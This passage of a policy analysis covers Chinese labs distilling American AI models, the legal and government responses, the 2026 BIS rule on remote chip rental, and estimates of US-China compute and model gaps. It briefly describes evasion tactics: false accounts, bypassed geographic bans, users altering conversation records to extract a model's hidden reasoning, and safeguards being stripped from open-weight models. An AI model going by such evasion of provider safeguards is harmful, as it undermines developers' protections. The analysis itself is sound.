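At an illustrative price of $20 per million tokens, 33 billion tokens of answers would cost about $660,000, which a company with thousands of chips could easily afford.

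Distillation saves little computing for a laboratory whose model is close to the teacher's level, but it can save a great deal for one that is far behind in some skill. A model of V4-Pro's size needs about 3 × 10²¹ operations to write 33 billion tokens, or 0.03% of what its training took. If it could write equally good answers at the first attempt, distillation would save almost nothing. The saving would be 0.3% of the training computation if the model needed ten attempts for each good answer, and about a third if it needed 1,000.

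### Contracts, copyright, trade secrets and computer fraud

Breach of contract is the simplest charge. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict using their models' output to build competing models, and Anthropic also bars customers in China. Toner notes that the American companies treated the campaigns as violations of their terms. But a breach is a private matter, and winning a case does little good if the accounts are in false names and the defendant's assets are in China.

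Copyright gives the companies limited help. American law protects only works with a human author, and the US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that writing a prompt does not usually make someone the author of the result. OpenAI's terms also give the customer any rights in the output. A student model mainly learns methods and facts from the answers, which copyright does not protect.

Trade secret law is more promising. A company's hidden reasoning and training data can be secrets, and the law forbids obtaining secrets by misrepresentation. Toner thinks that recreating a competitor's training data through distillation could "potentially" count. The defence would be that a company cannot keep secret what it sells to millions of customers, and that the law allows people to take a product apart to learn how it works. The companies could respond by citing *Compulife v. Newman*, a 2020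 appeals court decision. The court held that using a program to collect millions of insurance quotes from Compulife's database could be improper, even though anyone could get an individual quote.

The federal computer fraud law punishes access "without authorization". In *Van Buren v. United States*, the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that people do not exceed their authorised access merely because they use it for a forbidden purpose. A paying customer who breaks the rule on competing models may therefore not be violating this law. Someone who opens new accounts under false names after a ban is easier to prosecute. In 2016, an appeals court held that a company lacked authorisation to access Facebook once Facebook had told it to stop and blocked it.

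The House Select Committee on the CCP concedes that existing law does not always reach such conduct "cleanly". It wants the State Department to refer suitable cases to prosecutors under the Economic Espionage Act and the computer fraud law, and it wants Congress to define hostile distillation as a controlled transfer of technology, like an export. Its proposed definition would cover using false credentials, evading geographic limits, or breaching any terms that forbid training a competing model. The last provision would let a private company change what the government controls by editing its terms. The definition would cover an American start-up that trained a rival model on Claude's answers, just as it would cover MiniMax.

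### The reply that American laboratories took first

American AI companies trained their models on books, news articles and websites, mostly without asking the authors. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI over this in December 2023. In June 2025 a federal judge, William Alsup, ruled that it was legal for Anthropic to train on books it had bought, but not to keep a library of millions of pirated copies. Anthropic then agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion. Also in June 2025, the online forum Reddit accused Anthropic of collecting its users' posts in breach of its terms, an accusation similar to Anthropic's against DeepSeek. Anthropic disputed Reddit's claims.

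This weakens the companies' moral complaint. A company that considers it fair to learn from a novelist's work without permission has trouble explaining why nobody may learn from its chatbot. It can argue that a distilled model competes directly with the original, whereas Alsup found that a model trained on books does not replace them. It can also argue that the alleged distillers used thousands of false accounts, while most authors had published their work openly. The pirated library makes that second argument harder for Anthropic to make.

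China's commerce ministry said in July 2026 that American companies also distil Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). In September it repeated that some American firms had disclosed this themselves. Many Chinese developers publish their models for anyone to use, and DeepSeek's licence for R1 allows distillation. American firms that distil R1 therefore have the owner's permission, while Chinese firms that distil Claude do not.

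None of this affects the security argument, because the concern that a Chinese military laboratory will build a better cyberweapon doesn't depend on whether Anthropic paid for its books.

### The government takes up the charge

The White House adopted the companies' account in April 2026. In a memo, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns that used tens of thousands of proxy accounts. The administration promised to share information with companies and help them coordinate, but a Lawfare commentary described these measures as underwhelming. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that Kratsios also doubted distilled models would hold up over time, since any improvement in detection could hurt a developer that relies on extraction.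 Around the same time, the State Department told its diplomats to raise distillation with other governments, according to TechRadar.

On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory naming six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies listed the American models each company had allegedly targeted and described how the companies disguised their requests (The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). They alleged that the companies had extracted billions of tokens since 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker charge than saying the government directed them (Defense One (2026)).

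The agencies' boldest claim, as reported by CyberScoop, was that the campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. CyberScoop also reported that the agencies drew their conclusion about Chinese policy from the scale of the effort. Ten billion tokens would be 0.03% of V4-Pro's training text. That is enough to matter in the final stage of training, but scale alone cannot show that the campaigns were the core of anyone's strategy. The agencies would need evidence from inside the companies, which they may have but be unable to publish.

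By mid-October the government had added nobody to the Entity List over distillation, according to Zhou (2026) in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. In April the House Select Committee on the CCP had recommended that Congress direct BIS to consider DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax for the list. In June the administration was holding back DeepSeek's listing, among others, although an interagency panel had approved it, Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*.

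Adding a company to the Entity List may not achieve much. The list restricts controlled goods, software and technology, and a chatbot's reply to a question is hard to fit into any of those categories. Companies headquartered in China already need a licence for advanced chips. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, has been on the list since January 2025, yet the American standards agency NIST judged a model Z.AI released in 2026 to be the most capable open-weight model so far at cyberattacks. A listing would make it harder for a company to get H200 licences and other American supplies, which would be a punishment and perhaps a deterrent, but it would not cut off access to American models.

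The House returned to the subject on 20 November, when its Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee published a report. They had spent seven months studying why American companies use Chinese open-weight models, drawing on documents and briefings from Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They found that American businesses choose these models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the leading American ones. The committees concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models, and that American firms help to supply the data. If so, American laboratories are harmed both when a competitor copies their models' answers and when it sells the resulting model to their customers for less.

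The committees also warned that anyone can strip the safeguards from Z.AI's published model for a few thousand dollars of computing. Anthropic makes the related argument that distilled models are unlikely to keep the protections of the models they copy. The danger is real, but it comes more from publishing models than from distilling them, because users can remove the safeguards from any open-weight model, including an American one trained entirely on its developer's own data.

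The committees recommended that Congress both support open American alternatives and make extraction harder. Toner warned senators that measures strict enough to stop distillers would also flag legitimate customers. Toner also warned that a narrow focus on distillation could draw effort away from worse threats, such as the theft of a model's parameters, which gives the thief the whole model rather than some of its skills.

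### Beijing's defence and the disagreement over causes

China's foreign ministry called the September advisory "unfounded accusations and smears" (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). The commerce ministry responded in more detail on 9 September. Its spokesperson called distillation a neutral and common technique that American firms also use, accused the United States of double standards and promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington punished Chinese companies for it (Xinhua, 2026, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*).

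The ministry is right about the technique, but it did not address the American complaint, which, at least in Anthropic's detailed version, is about false accounts and evaded bans. Chinese officials were more flexible in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as standard practice but said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, AsiaOne reported, citing an American official. They made no firm commitments. Beijing also has a practical reason to protect the method, since official documents encourage distillation as a way to put cheap, small models into factories, though they do not tell companies to distil American models.

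In the same Reuters account, an American official familiar with the Chengdu talks said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. But two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was one factor among several, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Toner accepts that the campaigns happened but thinks distillation is unlikely to be the primary factor.

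The answer affects how people judge the chip controls. Anthropic argues that observers wrongly take Chinese progress as proof that the controls have failed, when much of it comes from distilling American models. On that view, the controls work better than they seem to, and Washington needs to stop distillation as well. If the two people who spoke to Reuters are right, stopping it would slow Chinese laboratories for a while, but most of their progress would continue.

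The public evidence favours the more modest view. Distillation probably explains part of the speed with which Chinese laboratories match each new skill of American models, but much less of their underlying ability. DeepSeek published its methods for running large models cheaply, and other laboratories have adopted them. It could not have got these methods from a chatbot's answers. R1-Zero also learned to reason without worked examples. But the 2025 experiments show that a small number of good answers can save a great deal of work on a particular skill, and companies would be unlikely to maintain thousands of accounts if distillation were useless.

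American companies tightened their defences against distillation during 2026, which offers a better test of how much Chinese developers depend on it. Zhou reported that Anthropic, for example, stopped users from altering the record of a conversation to extract Claude's reasoning. In November two people told Reuters that Z.AI had missed its planned release of GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). One of them said that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. If losing the answers of American models did delay a flagship model, that would suggest they were more than a minor convenience. But the claim about safeguards comes from a single unnamed person, and a model four times the size of the company's previous one could easily run late anyway. That same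 week Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which reuses an existing model of 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets it match models three or four times as large.

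## 2025 to 2026: Chinese firms' use of chips outside China, and the remote-access rule

A laboratory that trains its models on American models' answers still needs chips to do so. Chinese companies use many chips that have never entered China. They can buy these chips through a foreign subsidiary or rent time on chips that another company owns. Sellers have needed a licence to supply such subsidiaries since 2023. The United States began restricting rentals on 19 November 2026.

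### Buying through a foreign subsidiary

The licence requirement for Chinese firms' subsidiaries applies wherever the chips are going, but the AI Diffusion Rule made the requirement's status less clear. In January 2025 that rule replaced several earlier licence requirements with a worldwide one. BIS announced in May that it would not enforce the new rule, but it left the text in the regulations. A seller could argue that the old requirement for subsidiaries no longer existed and that BIS had said it would not enforce the new one.

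BIS rejected that reading on 31 May 2026. It reminded exporters that the earlier regulations were still in place, including the licence requirement for companies headquartered in China, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026). In BIS's view no gap had existed, so anyone who had supplied a Chinese subsidiary without a licence since May 2025 may have broken the law.

Such a seller would have a reasonable defence, at least against criminal charges, which require a wilful violation. BIS had waited a year before correcting the reading. Morrison Foerster also says the November 2026 rule "restores" some earlier licence requirements, which suggests that the text needed correcting.

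### Renting chips from another company

A Malaysian company with no Chinese owner could avoid the question by buying the chips itself and renting them to ByteDance. BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing capacity was not an export. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that BIS took a similar view of software, so a foreign customer could run a program on an American server as long as the customer could not download the code. BIS could have attached conditions about remote users to its export licences, but not for chips shipped to Malaysia or Japan, because those shipments needed no licence.

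Chinese companies signed large contracts on this basis. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, according to *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, a Carnegie Endowment analysis by Tan (2026). That is $80,000 per chip, more than the roughly $70,000 DePue assumed it would cost to buy one, so the contract presumably runs for several years. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia to train AI for finance and science.

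Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Blackwell B200 Chips Are Reportedly Accessible to China’s ByteDance* relayed another *Journal* report that ByteDance was working with a Malaysian cloud company to use B200s. The project is expected to house about 36,000 chips. Tan counts at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities that sought restricted American technology through cloud services in other countries.

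Questions about whose chips trained Kimi K3, a 2026 model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, drew more attention to the practice.

### How much computing power China rents

No company or government publishes a total for how much American computing power Chinese firms rent through the cloud. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, set an upper and a lower bound. The upper bound starts with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents of American AI chips sold between 2022 and the end of 2025. King removes sales to China and to companies that do not rent out computing, which leaves about 16 million. He then removes the chips that cloud companies set aside for leading American laboratories, which leaves about 11 million. Sorting through the smaller buyers reduces the total to about 9 million, which Chinese customers would reach only if they rented every available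 chip.

The lower bound, 670,000 H100-equivalents, comes from rentals that journalists and companies have reported. King thinks the true number is probably close to that figure, if the reports are accurate. Analysts at ChinaTalk ran a simulation and got about 1 million.

King calculates that even the lower bound would increase the compute available to Chinese companies by more than 60%. That lower bound is about the same as Epoch AI's central estimate of all the chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. A Chinese laboratory could rent this computing power openly, with a contract and technical support that smugglers don't provide.

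ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* provides a rough check from the demand side. It estimates, partly through what its analyst calls "vibes-based guessing", that China's AI industry uses about 2.8 million H100-equivalents of compute. Epoch AI's figures imply that China legally imported or made about 1.1 million in 2024 and 2025, and smuggling added perhaps 660,000. Subtracting both leaves about 1 million for renting, which matches the simulation's result. The match may be luck, since the smuggling figure alone could be anywhere from about 290,000 to 1.6 million.

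Cloud companies' billing records could replace much of this guesswork, but King knows of no company that reports a total for its Chinese customers to the government. ChinaTalk argues that Washington should be able to see into cloud companies' operations even if it does not restrict them.

Nvidia had begun to limit overseas rentals of its chips to Chinese firms before the government did. Downing (2026) reported on 9 November, in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, that the company's overseas cloud partners faced a 51% quota for non-Chinese customers. A partner could presumably still rent nearly half its capacity to Chinese customers. Downing also reported that the black-market price of a rack of B300s, a newer Blackwell chip, had risen sharply to $2.8 million. Renting and smuggling are partly substitutes, so limits on renting are likely to make smuggling more profitable.

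### What the rule requires

BIS released the rule on 16 November and it took effect three days later. A seller of controlled AI chips, or of servers that contain them, now needs a licence if it knows they will go into a data centre abroad that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Compute is significant if the chips available to those companies have a combined total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12,000,000.

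The rule applies regardless of where the data centre is, and regardless of where the customer is if its ultimate parent is Chinese. It covers, for example, a Japanese company that rents chips to Tencent's subsidiary in London. BIS reviews these applications case by case, a more lenient standard than it applies to selling the same chips directly. A seller faces a presumption of denial if ByteDance wants to own Blackwell chips in Malaysia, but not if a local company wants them to serve ByteDance.

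A data centre's owner or operator also needs a licence if the centre starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold after receiving its chips, even if it bought them second-hand. The rule still applies if a company builds the chips into a foreign machine. American law often exempts foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts, but Morrison Foerster points out that this exemption does not apply here.

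The rule adds together the chips in "linked data centers", which share resources and balance work over a network as one system. This prevents an operator from staying under the threshold by dividing one customer's chips among several buildings. Large cloud companies connect their sites this way, so a company with small Chinese customers in five countries may have to count them all together. The law firm suggests such companies consider separating the chips that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

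Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those without one by then "face future export restrictions". In 2025 BIS took an average of 62 days to process a licence application, so an operator would have to apply by 17 December 2026 to expect an answer in time. The threat of restrictions is serious for a company that wants Nvidia's next generation of chips, but less so if it already has all the chips it needs.

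The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", which choose the videos or products that a website shows each user. BIS considers them harmless. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) gives TikTok's local operations as an example of who benefits. But TikTok's owner, ByteDance, also develops language models, and the same chips can do both jobs. To apply the exemption, the operator would need to know what its customer is running, but cloud companies generally say they do not look.

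A separate part of the rule requires a licence for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. BIS thinks these countries pose a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies with an American parent are exempt from this requirement if the exporter files reports, but they are not exempt from the limits on remote access. Stan (2026) describes the reports as monthly in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. Microsoft, for example, can import chips into Malaysia without the country licence, but its supplier still needs a licence under the remote-access limits if the supplier knows that the chips will serve Alibaba above the threshold.

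BIS did not write the rule itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which uses the administration's new name for AI, says the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". BIS's statement came while the Commerce Department was under criticism for its handling of the Megaspeed case. It also leaves open who will interpret the rule, because BIS staff will have to decide on applications using definitions that other departments chose.

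### What 12,000,000 TPP amounts to

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 757 of them stay just under the threshold and 758 exceed it. The limits for the main chips are:

| | TPP per chip | Chips under the threshold | Full servers or racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 757 | 94 servers of eight chips |
| B200 | about 36,000 | about 333 | 41 servers of eight chips, or 4 racks of 72 |

A fifth Blackwell rack would exceed the threshold, which is about 1.5% of what the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed a whole country.

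All the contracts with known chip numbers far exceed the threshold. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips have about 7 times its computing power, Tencent's 15,000 have 45 times, and the 36,000 planned for ByteDance in Malaysia have 108 times.

The threshold would not prevent all training. If 333 B200s ran as efficiently as the chips that trained DeepSeek's V3, they could repeat that model's main training in about five months. Training V4-Pro would take them more than fourteen months, by which time rivals would have newer models. A company could still use 333 chips to adapt an existing model, test ideas or serve a fair number of users.

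Tan judged that INF Tech's 2,300 chips were enough to adapt a leading model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. That was a reasonable view in May 2026, but DePue has since estimated that DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on about the same number. If DePue is right, INF Tech, a little-known start-up, was renting a cluster large enough to train one of China's best models, so the lower threshold makes sense.

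### What the rule leaves open

Chinese companies can still rent chips inside the United States. The rule covers exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, and none of these happens when Nvidia sells a chip to a data centre in Texas. Even a Chinese company's American subsidiary can buy chips for use in the United States without an export licence.

The practice is not new. TweakTown's *Loophole* repeated an earlier report by The Information that ByteDance was renting Nvidia's best chips from Oracle in the United States and that China Telecom had similar arrangements with other providers. Rogelberg (2026), in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*, reported in December that the Commerce Department had allowed such use under both Biden and Trump. By one estimate, American data centres account for about 13% of China's remote access. That share of King's lower bound would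 be about 87,000 H100-equivalents, roughly fifteen times the computing power of the cluster DePue thinks trained V4-Pro.

That share could grow. Tan warned in May that closing only the foreign route would encourage Chinese firms to rent in the United States instead. So far they seem to have preferred other countries, probably because American agencies can collect intelligence more easily inside the United States. But a firm with no good alternative may accept the risk of being watched.

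A customer could also rent small numbers of chips from many unrelated providers. Ten data centres with 333 B200s each would have more chips than DePue's estimate for V4-Pro. Training one model across them would be difficult, because connections between cities are far slower than those inside a building. If the customer managed to do so, the sites might count as linked, though the operators might not know about one another. Inference is much easier to divide, because each site can run its own copy of a finished model and answer users without contacting the others. The rule therefore does much less to stop a Chinese company from serving customers abroad.

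The rule also depends on operators finding out who their customers are. A Chinese company can rent through a shell company with hidden owners and disguise its location with a virtual private network. Even a careful operator may miss this, and operators that need the money have little reason to look closely. Small rentals are especially hard to trace because an operator may have thousands of them.

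### Whether the law supports the rule

The Export Control Reform Act lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) control what happens to an American item abroad, including a change in its end use or end user within a foreign country. This authority supports the central part of the rule. BIS has long required licences for items intended for particular uses, as it did for Chinese supercomputers in 2022, and serving Chinese AI developers is another such use. BIS calls the rule a "logical extension" of the headquarters requirement.

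BIS has a weaker case against an operator that lawfully imported its chips years ago and now takes on a Chinese customer. The chips don't move, and the same company still runs the data centre. BIS has to argue that the new customer changes the chips' end use, although it had told companies since 2009 that providing computing was outside its regulations. Wiley reads the new rule as narrowing that position without entirely reversing it. A company challenging the rule could quote BIS's old letters, and American courts no longer have to defer to an agency's interpretation of an unclear law.

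But few companies may get the question before a court. The same act shields BIS from most of the ordinary lawsuits that companies bring against federal agencies, so a court might consider the question only when BIS penalises someone. A foreign operator that depends on Nvidia would probably rather lose a Chinese customer than risk a penalty.

The Remote Access Security Act would settle most of these doubts. It would extend export control law to remote access wherever the chips are, so BIS could require licences for renting chips in Texas as well as in Malaysia. Cloud providers would have to verify their customers, and BIS could seek civil and criminal penalties against those that did not comply. The bill would give BIS this power but would not require it to write any particular rule.

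The House passed a version of the bill in 2024 that stalled in the Senate, and has since passed a revised one. Its sponsor, the Republican Mike Lawler, calls cloud rentals the "weakest link" in the controls. *Weekly: On remote access compute*, in the newsletter Chip Briefing, described the bill as likely to pass the Senate. In December 2026, however, negotiators added three other chip bills to the annual defence bill, but not this one. Opponents of the November rule could cite the bill as evidence that BIS lacked the power to regulate remote access. Courts tend to give such arguments little weight, because Congress often passes laws to confirm a power that an agency may already have.

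### How host countries and data centres responded

Two Singaporean ministries responded within hours in a joint statement. They said they were "studying the details of this new measure carefully", speaking to affected companies and looking for ways to give Singaporean companies "trusted access". They did not dispute Washington's right to make the rule, and added that Singapore does not condone companies using the country to get around other countries' export controls. The statement is milder than the Dutch objections to the MATCH Act, perhaps because Singapore is investigating chip diversion and needs American goodwill to keep importing chips.

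Garekar described the measure as a crackdown that could "snuff out" Southeast Asia's data centre boom. Singaporean operators now have to check who directly and indirectly owns their customers, and they need a licence for each purchase of advanced chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Google can import the chips without the new country licence. International customers that want to be sure of getting new chips therefore have a reason to choose an American cloud company, even for a data centre in Singapore. Washington may see that as an advantage, but it gives local governments a reason to complain that a security rule also helps American firms.

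The rule also threatens existing business. Before it took effect, analysts expected the region's data centre market to exceed $30 billion by 2030, and Chinese customers had reserved much of the capacity for five to seven years, according to Tan. Operators typically borrow against such contracts to build. If BIS refuses a licence in the third year of a seven-year contract, the operator still has the debt and must find another customer for thousands of chips. The company that serves Tencent in Japan faces the same February deadline, although Japan is not among the five countries that now need licences.

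Nvidia warned customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits under the new rule (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*). The rule also makes claims about the legal status of earlier projects that gave Chinese companies remote access, and Morrison Foerster calls these claims "contestable". A company that relied on the 2009 letter may now have to defend a deal it thought was lawful. The rule already applies, but companies can object to any part of it until 19 January 2027.

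BIS says it may also respond to governments that fail to act against evasion, with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status for the country in American export law. This threat puts more pressure on Malaysia and Singapore than a fine for one operator would. But it could also lead Southeast Asian data centres to buy Huawei's chips to avoid American paperwork, and to adopt Chinese technical standards along with them. Huawei has few chips to spare for export, so this is more of a concern for later years.

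### The arguments for leaving rental open

Renting gives the chip's owner more control than selling does. Heim and Egan pointed out in a public comment, *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service*, that cloud providers can already monitor and limit how much compute each customer uses, because they bill for it. They proposed requiring providers to identify their customers as well. A smuggled chip in Shenzhen sends no usage records to anyone. Renting may also help American intelligence agencies, since the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets them collect information about foreigners abroad from American cloud companies.

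It is unclear how much the government learns. Billing records show how many chips a customer used and for how long, but not whether the customer was training a model for weapons research or for a shopping site. American surveillance law also works best with American providers, while the large known contracts in Japan and Malaysia are with local ones. Requiring reports would address this better than leaving the market alone, and the November rule and Heim and Egan's proposal both move toward requiring them.

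Supporters of renting also point to the revenue. Chinese customers pay for American chips and for data centres that American cloud companies may own, and SemiAnalysis has described ByteDance as Oracle's largest customer. Nvidia argues that renting, like selling, keeps foreign developers committed to American technology. Those who want controls reply that renting hurts other American companies, because a Chinese laboratory can use rented chips to build a model that competes with OpenAI's or Anthropic's around the world, and can build it sooner than with Chinese chips.

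Some analysts would leave renting open while the risk is tolerable and close it if China's AI becomes more threatening, because a cloud provider can cut off a customer within minutes, while Washington cannot take back a chip it has let Nvidia sell. Washington can use the threat of a cutoff only once, and using it early encourages Beijing to speed up its own chip production. China could also retaliate, as it did with rare earths in October 2025. BIS issued its rule only about ten days after the two governments extended their trade truce.

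The threat weakens as Chinese chips improve, however, and Beijing is already steering its companies towards them. Cutting off a customer also does not take away the models it has already trained, because a laboratory can download a model's parameters when training ends and run the model in China on Huawei's chips. If Washington ended the rental only after a dangerous model appeared, it would stop the next model, but the laboratory could still use the existing one.

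BIS reviews applications case by case, so it can still approve some rentals, with conditions on reporting and use. It could let Tencent keep renting chips in Japan while refusing to let ByteDance rent more in Malaysia, or use either decision in the next round of trade talks.

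## The end of 2026: how far ahead American computing power and models are

By most estimates, the United States had six or seven times as much compute in late 2026 as Chinese companies could use. Yet the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by well under a year.

### What China's total consists of

Chinese companies import AI chips lawfully, buy smuggled ones, use chips designed in China and rent chips abroad. After the Supermicro indictment of March 2026, ChinaTalk estimated how much compute came from each source:

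| Source | H100-equivalents | Range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1,345,000 | 16% |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | 32% |
| Rented chips | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | 36% |
| Total | about 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | 100% |

The chips inside China come to about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, and an official Chinese figure offers a partial check on that number. A speech on the website of China's National Data Administration puts the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. (One petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second.) That equals about 1.6 million H100s if the figure counts 16-bit operations, or half as many if it counts 8-bit operations.

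The lawful imports include nearly 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100s because H100-equivalents measure arithmetic speed. By memory speed, the same chips would count as nearly 1.8 million H100s, so the total understates how well equipped China is to run models.

The figure for Chinese-designed chips may overstate what China can manufacture. Huawei accounts for about 700,000 of the 904,000, from 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs. Those chips contain about 1.9 million processor dies. The House Select Committee on the CCP alleges that Huawei obtained nearly three million TSMC dies through Sophgo, which Sophgo denies. If the allegation is true, much of this computing power may come from dies made in Taiwan.

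Distance is probably less of a problem for Chinese companies training large models on rented chips than ChinaTalk suggests. ChinaTalk doubts that they can do large training runs this way, because of the delay in sending signals over long distances. But the chips exchange results inside the data centre, so the distance to Beijing matters only for sending the training data and fetching the finished model. Alibaba and ByteDance have reportedly trained models this way. The smuggled chips may be harder to use, since Nvidia will not service them if they break.

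### Why the smuggled share varies

The share of China's compute that comes from smuggling depends on whether the total includes rented chips. By ChinaTalk's figures, 452,000 (25%) of the 1,816,000 H100-equivalents inside China are smuggled. The smuggled share falls to 16% if the total also includes the 1,026,000 that Chinese companies rent, which brings it to 2,842,000.

Epoch AI's higher estimate of smuggling also becomes a smaller share of China's compute when rented chips are counted. Its median of 660,000 is a little over a third of the compute inside China, but less than a quarter of the total once ChinaTalk's estimate of rented chips is included. Epoch AI notes that at the top of its range, 1.6 million, smuggled chips would make up most of China's AI compute, but with rented chips included, that share would be a little over 40%.

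Smuggled and rented chips together account for 52% of ChinaTalk's total. Grunewald's *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (November 2026) put their combined share at "almost half". The combined share is the more useful figure for judging the rules of late 2026, which target both routes.

Later evidence on smuggling is mixed. Nvidia says it identified "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips after visiting more warehouses, which would remove most of the 50,000-chip gap in its earlier count. But two people who know a former Megaspeed executive told The Information that she had helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China, according to Grunewald. No court has ruled on that allegation. Nanos and colleagues count 1.5 gigawatts of restricted chips in China. If those amount to about two million H100-equivalents, China's total would be about 4.4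 million.

ChinaTalk's total also leaves out the H200s that Washington approved in December 2025. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 had entered the mainland by November 2026, too few to change the total much. The 600,000 reportedly in storage in Hong Kong would increase the total by about a fifth if Beijing let them in.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, published a higher and more recent estimate in October. It put China's compute at 4.6 million H100-equivalents, including about 1 million rented, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report based on the *South China Morning Post*. The institute expected 8.8 million in 2027, including 2.8 million rented by Chinese companies. About 65% of the 2027 total would come from chips designed in the United States.

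### The American side of the comparison

ChinaTalk compares China's total with Epoch AI's estimate of about 20 million H100-equivalents for the whole world. Subtracting China's 2.8 million leaves about 17 million, or six times China's total. China's total could be from 1.8 to 4.8 million, so the ratio could be from three to ten. The 17 million is an upper limit for the United States, because it includes chips that companies in Europe, Japan and elsewhere use.

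*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) counted large AI computing systems instead of chips sold. The United States had about 75% of the total performance in its dataset and China 15%, a ratio of five to one. In the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, Dan Wang put the American advantage at roughly seven to one in November 2026. The Institute for Progress puts it at about 16 to one, but only for training compute. Wang's ratio and the institute's can both be right if Chinese companies use a larger share of their chips to serve customers than American companies do.

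National totals do not show whether a country has enough chips in one place for the largest training runs, which CSIS considers the more important question. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to study a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres. The campus can supply up to 286 megawatts to AI computers. Cottier and Bye estimate that it has about 7% of the compute of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, and expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028.

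China has less trouble finding buildings and electricity than chips. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts end-of-2026 data centre capacity at over 24 gigawatts in China and 56 gigawatts in the United States. The US figure is little more than twice China's, although published estimates for China differ by a factor of 15. Jensen Huang has argued that China could make up for weaker chips by using more of them, asking on a podcast, "AI is a parallel computing problem, isn't it?" (quoted in ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*). China may well have enough electricity for this, but it would also need many more chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, even with stockpiled and smuggled memory.

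### How far Chinese models trail

Analysts can measure the lag by counting the months between an American model first reaching a certain score and a Chinese model matching it. The Institute for Progress put the lag at about 6.5 months in October 2026, and Wang put it at six to nine months in November. Later that month, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, partly because of export controls and the crackdown on distillation.

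In April DeepSeek had estimated that V4-Pro was only three to six months behind in reasoning. That estimate covered one model and one kind of ability, so these figures are weak evidence that the lag grew during 2026. Z.AI's failure to release GLM-5.5 on schedule is somewhat better evidence that Chinese developers were slowing down.

Other researchers see almost no American lead in AI models. A 2026 Stanford University study concluded that China "appears to have nearly erased any U.S. lead", according to the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026), Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues rated the G7 countries and their partners dominant in chips and cloud computing but level with China in models. In September, Everlyn and colleagues placed China "at the frontier", citing Z.AI's GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.

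These judgements conflict less than they appear to. If the best score on a test rises by only three points in six months, a model that is six months behind is also three points behind. One analyst may call that gap a clear lag and another parity.

### Why the lag is so short

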